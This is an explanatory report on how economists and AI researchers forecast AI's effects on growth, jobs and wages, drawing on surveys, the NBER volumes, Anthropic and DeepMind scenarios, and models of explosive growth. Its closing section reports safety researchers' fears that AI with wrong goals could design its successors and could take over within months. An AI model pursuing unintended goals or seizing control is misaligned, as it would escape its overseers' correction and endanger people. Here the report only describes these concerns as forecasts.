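Its contributors also included philosophers and technologists. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* lists Anna Yelizarova's proposal for a "global dividend" that would share AI's gains across borders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk, proposed that private AI companies operate within frameworks set by governments. Four researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, used game theory to study how the United States and China might move from racing to cooperating.

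By July 2026, support for acting early had spread well beyond this group. More than 200 economists, AI researchers and company figures, including at least 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now", according to Turing Post's *If We Must Act Now on AI*. In the same week, Acemoglu said in Guggenheim's *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026) that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

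### Economists inside AI companies

Korinek now leads research at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company's Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which thanks Acemoglu and Restrepo among its outside readers. It says that the views are the authors' own and that Anthropic's model Claude helped with the research and writing.

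Google DeepMind advertised for a chief AGI economist in January 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, became its director of AGI economics. The group's first research paper, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), came out in October. It tries to explain why AI agents have improved so quickly while the economy has hardly changed. Companies stop growing partly because large numbers of people are hard to coordinate, so an agent that is excellent on its own may not change much. Agents that also coordinated well could make firms far larger than today's. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment, a prediction economists can check as data arrive.

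In July 2026, Jacobs and Imas assessed eleven policies for managing disruption from AI in their paper *Economic Policy for AGI*. They asked whether each policy would preserve people's say over their lives and governments, protect their welfare, be practical to introduce, and hold up across different scenarios. A companion paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated multi-agent evaluation to compare 24 measures on work, welfare and tax. It favoured a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

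A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low. It might pay $12,000 a year to someone with no earnings and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone earning $10,000 would then receive $7,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000. The paper calls its strategy "least regret". The strategy is appealing because payments rise automatically if wages collapse and stay modest otherwise. But the cost would rise just as revenue from taxing wages fell, so the government would need another source of money.

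Anthropic has also published policy ideas, grouped by how fast AI might change the economy. Grants for training workers suit nearly all its scenarios, while publicly owned funds that give citizens a stake in AI revenue are meant for scenarios with faster change. The company says these ideas are not necessarily its own positions.

### Funding and independence

The NBER initiative behind the 2026 volume receives money from the Sloan Foundation, a charity, and from Microsoft, which sells AI. Disclosure statements published by the NBER show that companies, governments and nonprofits fund the Stanford lab Brynjolfsson directs, and that he was paid for some of his more than 400 talks. Agrawal reports consulting work, shares in technology companies and seats on two boards.

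It is hard to say which way economists' ties to AI companies would push their research. The companies benefit when investors expect a transformation, but may lose when governments expect one and regulate. Korinek had studied transformative AI for years before he joined Anthropic, so his job cannot explain why he took up the subject. An employer can still influence which questions its economists study and which results they publish. Outside researchers can check a published model, but not company data they haven't seen.

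### Does speculation crowd out evidence?

Economists who study hypothetical machines have less time to measure what real ones do. Theory alone can also support opposite predictions. In *July 2026*, Levine (2026), a researcher at DeepMind, describes two talks on AI and the size of firms. In one, AI agents make contracts so quick and cheap that specialists can work as independent businesses. In the other, AI makes central planning easier by processing information that used to be scattered. The NBER volume has a chapter on each mechanism. Both are plausible, and only data can show which is stronger.

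Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer that economists need theory to know what to measure, and that complete data would come too late. In their white paper, they propose seven groups of indicators, from the energy AI uses to interest rates, and call for earlier warnings of a growth explosion than Nordhaus's tests provide. Some of the 2026 volume is also about the present. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimate that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt.

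This answer is good as long as the agenda remains a small part of economics. It does not seem to have displaced other work, since central banks, the OECD and university economists have kept publishing studies of AI's current effects. But readers may forget the assumption behind the sixteen studies and mistake their conclusions for forecasts.

### Growth, jobs and catastrophe

Safety risks are one of the agenda's nine challenges, but only one of the volume's sixteen chapters is mainly about them. Four of the others are mainly about innovation, science and measurement; four about markets and firms; four about work, income and taxes; and three about information and decisions. The editors argue that some of these chapters also describe ways in which AI could go catastrophically wrong. For example, Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet show how AI that passes on information perfectly could leave nobody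 with a reason to produce any. That would be a serious harm, but very different from the disasters that most concern safety researchers.

The policy work has the same focus, since the DeepMind papers and Anthropic's list deal mostly with jobs, income and tax. Races between AI developers have received surprisingly little attention, given that the white paper presented them as a kind of problem economists already know how to analyse. Charles Jones's model has a single decision-maker and therefore no race, and none of the other fifteen chapters is mainly about races.

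## What economists forecast when surveyed, 2023 to 2026

The NBER's 2026 volume required contributors to assume that transformative AI existed, whether or not they expected it. Surveys show what economists do expect. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls more than 80 prominent economists in the United States and Europe. They respond to a statement and rate their confidence, and the centre gives confident answers more weight.

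### Polls of leading economists

| Date | Statement put to the US panel | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Using AI over the next ten years will substantially raise growth in income per person over the following two decades | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Late 2025 | AI will substantially raise growth in income per person over the next ten years | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| May 2026 | AI will substantially raise unemployment over the next ten years | 9% | Almost two thirds | 25% |
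| May 2026 | AI will reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers over the next ten years | 51% | 36% | 13% |

In the Clark Center's 2023 poll, *AI and Productivity Growth*, Nordhaus was the only one of 38 economists to disagree. The panel was less sure that AI would raise growth substantially more than the internet had, with 8 agreeing, 5 disagreeing and 25 uncertain. Richard Thaler, who disagreed, asked why AI should succeed where the internet and smartphones had failed to "move the needle".

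The question in the Clark Center's late 2025 poll, *AI and Growth*, covered the next ten years instead of roughly 2033 to 2053, so it was harder to agree with. The same share agreed, which suggests that the panel had become somewhat more optimistic. European economists gave nearly identical answers.

By May 2026 the panel worried more about pay than about jobs. In the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), 69% also agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain. Daron Acemoglu was unsure about high-skilled workers' earnings because he saw little evidence of harm to these workers outside coding.

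These polls don't show whether economists expect a modest boost to growth or an explosion. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a "substantial" effect as one large enough to make "a difference that matters". Olivier Blanchard agreed with the 2025 statement because he thought AI would probably raise productivity growth by half a percentage point or more, but someone who expected ten points would also have agreed.

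### Three scenarios for 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked for numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

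Respondents estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to describe AI best at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
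| Writing | Respectable short stories | Publishable novels | Prize-winning novels |
| Business | Short, well-defined office tasks | Projects lasting several days | Running a company as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots | Slowly load a dishwasher in some homes | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Do household and factory work almost anywhere, faster and more reliably than most people |

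The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

### The forecasts

The table gives median forecasts. Growth is the annual average over the five years up to the date shown, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
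|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38% | – | 30% | – |
| Chance of moderate progress | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | – | 15% | – |
| GDP growth, overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Participation, overall forecast | 61.0% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Participation if progress is rapid | 59.1% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
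| Wealth owned by the richest 10%, overall forecast | 73.2% | 75.0% | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% if progress is rapid | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The rapid scenario would change the economy a great deal, but Karger and colleagues point out that each change has a precedent. The last decade in which the United States economy grew faster than 3.5% a year was 1992 to 2001, labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last owned 80% of wealth in 1939. They attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

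Under rapid progress, typical households would gain much less than the economy as a whole. GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast, but median household income would be only 7% higher.

### Why so little extra growth?

On average, economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their overall growth forecast was close to the recent trend. These answers are consistent, because the median economist expected growth up to 2030 of 2.0% a year if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives about 2.5%. The gap of only 1.3 points between slow and rapid progress still needs explaining, since in the rapid scenario AI can outperform every freelance programmer and run a company.

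Economists' most common reason was slow adoption, as with electricity and computers. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected workers to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

They also expected power stations, chips and data centres to take years to build, and trade wars, ageing and lower immigration to offset some of AI's gains. Several doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some thought social unrest or people leaving work would reduce output. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year by 2050, half a percentage point faster than GDP.

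These are good reasons to expect modest growth before 2030, but weaker reasons to expect it in 2050. By then, firms would have had 20 years to adopt systems that could manage companies and do years of research in weeks, and those systems could speed up adoption. New power stations can also be built in less than 20 years. The economists who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh the obstacles.

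Economists were very uncertain about growth under the rapid scenario. The median economist gave an 80% range of 1.0 to 7.0% for growth in 2050, and the median AI expert gave 2.3 to 9.3%. Both ranges are far below explosive growth. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

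| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Economists' forecast of its effect on participation in 2030 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support of up to $25,000 a year | 71.8% | 78.5% | +1 point |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | None |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points |
| Guaranteed job paying at least $15 an hour | 13.7% | 57.1% | +2 points |

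Economists liked the job guarantee least, even though they expected it to keep more people in the labour force than any other policy. Their main objections to a basic income were that people would work less and that a 15% sales tax would have to pay for it.

The survey did not specify a scenario when it asked which policies respondents supported, so the answers mostly reflect an economy growing at 2.5%. Strong support for retraining does not mean economists think it would be enough if machines could do most jobs. Several wrote that AI might improve faster than people could retrain.

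### How far to trust the survey

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, and some of those did not meet the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of famous economists. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference. But no adjustment can correct for the differences between people who will spend eight hours forecasting AI's effects and those who won't, and it is hard to guess in which direction these differences bias the results.

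The survey also showed historical data beside the questions, which Karger and colleagues accept may have kept forecasts too close to past trends. Respondents could see that an earlier panel had given rapid progress about a 22% chance, but economists still gave it only 14% on average.

None of the questions asked for the chance of human extinction. Respondents were told to enter growth of −100% at any percentile where human economic activity had ceased, but the lowest percentile was the 10th, so the forecasts would not show a chance of extinction below 10%. The growth forecasts are therefore not evidence that economists consider AI safe.

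The scenarios also stop in 2030, so an economist forecasting growth in 2050 had to guess how much AI would improve over the following 20 years. Two economists who both imagined rapid progress might have had very different AI systems in mind.

### AI at the end of 2026

Some of what the scenarios describe for 2030 had already happened by late 2026. In the slow scenario, AI seldom solves hard problems and people make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. This no longer describes mathematics, because AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040.

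AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which puts them at or beyond the slow scenario, though not clearly at the moderate one. The moderate scenario also requires taxis that can drive anywhere a person can and robots that can work in any American home, and we can infer little about robots from AI's success in mathematics and code. If the moderate scenario's research advances arrived without its robots, experts would find it hard to decide which scenario matched 2030.

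Like economists, some other groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The growth forecasts have been more accurate so far, since US GDP grew by 2.1% in 2025. The labour share may be moving faster than economists expected. Their median forecast for 2030 was 54.3%, or 52.0% under rapid progress, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The survey calculated its starting level from an index, so the figures may not be exactly comparable.

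### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the economists' survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since mid-2025 it has sent monthly questions to computer scientists, economists, and AI industry and policy experts, and to separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public.

In February 2026, LEAP used a shorter version of the economists' survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the main survey's figure, but forecast the same 2.5% growth up to 2030. LEAP's economists expected 4.0% growth for 2050 under rapid progress, and its computer scientists expected 5.5%. The higher probability could reflect events during the winter, or just a different sample.

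Panelists raised their expectations further in the spring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They rated AI's importance on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier raised their average score for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. The median expert still did not expect AGI until 2050, under a strict definition that requires AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

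AI nearly reached one of that survey's forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. During the survey, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours on the same measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

LEAP has also asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance by 2050 at 2% without assuming any scenario.

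The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 about the benefits of AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Growth in developing countries would stay near 6%, partly because robots might bring manufacturing back to rich countries. US life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow. That gain is far smaller than the extra century of life Charles Jones assumed in his model of extinction risk.

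LEAP has asked its experts about both growth and catastrophe. The median expert expects much faster growth and a much higher risk of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid. Economists made up less than a quarter of the experts in February, so these are not economists' forecasts.

### Are economists changing their minds?

The New York Times, as quoted by Semafor, reported that economists had mostly doubted that AI was affecting employment but were "starting to take seriously the possibility" that it soon could. In a mid-2026 survey by Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, 52% of economists expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the following year, while 35% expected a net gain. More expected pressure on the wages of graduates (57%) than on those of workers without a degree (34%).

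Because a drag on employment can be mild, this is compatible with the Clark Center's May poll, in which only 9% expected unemployment to rise substantially. None of these surveys shows the same economists changing their answers. The best evidence on this comes from LEAP, which asked the same people twice about AI's importance. Of those who answered both times, 74% changed their answer by no more than one point on the ten-point scale.

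## The 2026 dispute over double-digit growth

The median economist's forecast of 2.5% growth is far below what several people in the AI industry expect. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who earlier worked on growth and existential risk, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, in a post that Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, although a doubling can also take several years.

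In September 2026, economists at Anthropic published scenarios in which growth reaches between 2.4% and 15.4% by 2030, and Moll and Imas explained why they consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups. About 62% have cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI affects only these jobs in their model. The rest, such as electricians and cooks, keep all their tasks because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

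As in Acemoglu's estimate, the productivity gain is the product of how much work AI can affect, how much of that work people use it for, and how much it helps. The scenarios also differ in how often AI does the work alone. When it does, the pay for that work moves from employees to the owners of machines.

| Assumption for January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect, as a share of all work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
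| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI, as a share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

As AI takes over cognitive work, employers want fewer cognitive workers at the old wage. Wages fall gradually, closing about half of the gap each year, so firms lay people off in the meantime. Other occupations need more workers as the economy grows, but employers take time to advertise those jobs, and a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find work move between cognitive and other occupations. Korinek and colleagues assume that looking for work in the other group is about half as effective as usual in the substantial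 scenario and a quarter as effective in the extreme one.

| Result in January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
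| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

(The labour share starts from a conventional 60%, so only its changes are comparable with the official figure of 52.8%.)

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group gain almost nothing. Suppose output without AI would have been 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. With AI, output is 132 and workers receive 45% of it, still about 60, while owners receive about 73. Cognitive workers' income falls from 37 to 26, and other workers' income rises from 23 to 34. Transferring about 12, or 9% of GDP, from owners and other workers would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else with 95, compared with 63 without AI. Korinek and colleagues point out that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new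 technology.

The split between lower pay and lost jobs depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6% in the extreme scenario, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions. The team surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in the year to January 2030, and a quarter of the results were around 10% or higher.

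### How rich in 15 years?

Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. Growth of 16.6% a year multiplies income by ten in 15 years and by 100 in 30. Growth of 30% a year multiplies it by 51 in 15 years, and doubling every year multiplies it by about 33,000 over the same period.

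Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so the 15.4% in their extreme scenario is 16.6% as an ordinary percentage, the same rate as in Moll and Imas's tenfold example.

This argument works well against claims that growth will stay in double digits, but less well against claims of a short burst. If the economy grew by 15% a year for five years and then by 2% a year for ten, people would be about 2.5 times as rich after 15 years, not far above the doubling that Moll and Imas treat as plausible.

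### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas agree that growth theory allows an explosion, but they think double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together.

**Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4% of work in mid-2026. To reach 30% by January 2030, that share would have to double roughly every nine and a half months. In *AI in 2040*, a discussion between two Epoch AI researchers, one says AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared. But even firms that have adopted AI use it for few of their tasks. This is a good reason to doubt the extreme scenario for 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt something similar by 2040.

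**People keep spending on what machines produce.** The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle criticised the Anthropic scenarios on this point in December. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Coyle (2026) objects that studies of AI focus on how much more people could produce and seldom address what they would want it for. A scribe in 1450 might have predicted that printing would become the main source of growth. Within 50 years, presses were producing millions of books a year, yet printing is now 0.5% of British GDP and electricity generation about 2%. Coyle expects AI's share to fall in the same way, as value shifts towards trust and human relationships.

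Coyle's examples show that one product cannot drive growth forever, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that could help make most products. The Anthropic model also accounts for part of her point. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so spending shifts towards work AI cannot do and wages outside the cognitive occupations rise by a third. But it also assumes that people will buy whatever the economy can produce, and she is right that nobody has tested this for a 32% increase within four years.

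**In the Anthropic model, someone buys the extra output and firms invest enough to produce it.** If workers' total income stays flat, owners of capital must buy nearly all the extra output, and they tend to save more of their income. The model leaves out the possibility that layoffs reduce demand and so cause further layoffs. Investment looks like the bigger obstacle. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. At the model's ratio of capital to output, that requires about two years of US GDP, or roughly $60 trillion, in extra investment within three and a half years. Goldman Sachs estimates companies' AI spending over five years at $7.6 trillion. Korinek and colleagues accept that they assume more capital than Americans' usual saving could provide, and expect some of the money to come from abroad. If capital responds much less to higher returns,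 GDP is 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% lower than without AI.

Current investment is consistent with less extreme growth expectations. Wachter and Wachter use it to infer an expected long-term growth rate of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk.

**AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that such incidents are a worry even if growth is slow. When every link in an economy matters, improving one adds little, but breaking one can do a lot of damage, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. To cut growth from 15% to 10% for a year, however, such attacks would have to cost about 5% of GDP, or $1.5 trillion. Repeated attacks, or strict limits on AI after a bad one, could reduce growth for longer.

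**AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.** Sustained double-digit growth probably requires this, but a short burst might not. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and nearly all the growth comes from automating existing work and building more capital. Moll and Imas are therefore too strict in requiring all five assumptions, although the scenario does assume rapid progress in AI itself.

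### The bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes rebounds from recessions, and AI systems do not count as people. The three have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these four-to-one odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%.

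Anthropic's extreme scenario would settle the bet in early 2030, since output per person grows by about 16% in the year to that January. But if output per person grew by 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, Moll would win the bet despite being wrong about growth, since he and Imas had called such rates extremely unlikely.

### How much do weak links slow growth?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure their effect. Charles Jones also helped write the Anthropic scenarios.

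Jones and Tonetti combined official data on US industries since 1950 with a list of which tasks each industry had automated and when. They got the list from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call this measurement "heroic". They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's.

A firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine that costs the same, but it gains later because the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that private business would have missed 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023 if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950.

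They then used these results to project growth under two assumptions:

- If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If the whole economy starts to automate and improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060.

Growth takes so long to explode because most of the gain comes from the last tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and unlimited machines, automating a tenth of all tasks can raise output by at most 23%. Automating half can quadruple it, and automating nine tenths can multiply it by 100.

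Both projections include weak links, so they differ because of how fast automation proceeds and machines improve. The same is true of the gap between Jones and Tonetti's 2.5% and the Anthropic scenario's 15.4%, since that scenario also treats tasks as poor substitutes for each other. Coey's explanation is therefore incomplete, because economists who agree about weak links can still disagree enormously about growth if they expect AI to take over tasks at different speeds.

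People who expect explosive growth can use this to answer Jones and Tonetti. Potlogea and Ho use Epoch AI's model, which also has weak links (its elasticity is about 0.6), and find that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70% of them. Past automation was slow partly because engineers had to design a new machine for each job, whereas one AI system can learn many jobs. If so, even the computer industry's record is a poor guide to how fast automation could go.

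Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, add that the systems may improve themselves faster than people have improved them. Together these points make the best case for explosive growth, because its proponents accept that bottlenecks exist and dispute only how long they will last.

The remaining bottlenecks may not involve people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects limits such as energy to matter most after 2030, and sees robots' problems as mainly ordinary hardware engineering. Some work, such as caring for people with dementia, might stay human, but factories and power stations could expand without it. That is a good point about how much the economy could produce, but the Baumol effect could still slow measured growth.

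### When AI does the research

Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, has also published a very different model. His 2026 NBER paper with Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, finds that growth could become infinite within six years if AI fully automated software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors.

Their model has two feedback loops. Better technology in one field makes research in others more productive, as when faster chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Ideas tend to get harder to find, however, which counteracts both loops.

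Suppose a 1% improvement in technology leads, through both loops, to a further improvement of 0.9%, which leads to another of 0.81%, and so on. The total comes to about 10%, and the process fades. If each round is instead 1.1 times the size of the one before, growth keeps accelerating.

According to World Commerce Review's summary of the research, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the result depends on labour's share of income, how fast ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Computer hardware matters most, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly there than in other fields.

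The 13% looks surprisingly low next to Jones and Tonetti's results. Aghion and colleagues had shown that partial automation never causes an explosion when tasks are strong bottlenecks for each other, so 13% cannot be enough in that case. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI keeps taking over further tasks fast enough, so their result also depends on the speed of automation.

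Anthropic's scenarios leave out most of this feedback. In them, AI helps research only by enlarging the economy and therefore the research budget, and new ideas do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect through research is likely a lower bound.

The evidence on whether AI research could accelerate by itself is finely balanced. Eth and Davidson find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort leads to 1.07 doublings in the amount of research a fixed stock of chips can do. A value above 1 would sustain acceleration, provided AI also keeps learning new research tasks, but the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52.

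AI researchers might also run short of chips for experiments, a constraint Tadepalli's model omits. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this constraint as the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If the elasticity is well below one, a million extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips to test their ideas on.

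### What data could settle by 2031

Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading and how much it raises productivity. GDP will be slow to show this because it hardly differs between Anthropic's scenarios before 2028, and an unrelated shock could hide small differences. The share of work done with AI should be more informative. By the paper's formulas, it will be about 2% in January 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. To distinguish the scenarios, surveys would have to measure how much of their work people do with AI, because the share of firms that use it at all reveals little about this.

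Better measurement could also narrow the dispute about AI research. Tadepalli finds that how fast AI systems become more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration happens. The acceleration happens in none of his simulations with the slowest rates of improvement and in 85% of those with the fastest. Estimates of the actual rate differ tenfold, and AI companies have much of the data that could improve them.

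The weak-links argument can be tested with wage data. If AI takes over office work while other tasks remain bottlenecks, pay for electricians and carers should rise quickly relative to office workers' pay. This rise should not occur if robots remove those bottlenecks too. Coyle's prediction can also be tested, because it implies that spending on AI services would stop growing as a share of the economy once they became cheap and common.

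The longer-term questions will stay open. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and Jones and Tonetti put a growth explosion more than 30 years away even in their faster case. Growth of 3% in 2031 would rule out Anthropic's extreme scenario, but it would be about equally consistent with an explosion in 2060 and with none at all.

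## Why economists and safety researchers expected different things

While economists argued about growth in 2030 and beyond, some safety researchers had begun to forecast developments only months away. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might advance rapidly in that year.

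### What safety researchers expect

The forecast concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. All the forecasters expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

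A report by the testing organisation METR did most to change their minds. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical speed, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low end AI alone would be making progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

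Lifland and colleagues think companies do not yet know how to give such a system the goals they intend. They fear that a system with the wrong goals would design its successors, and they want the whole industry to pause.

Other safety researchers disagree with them about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

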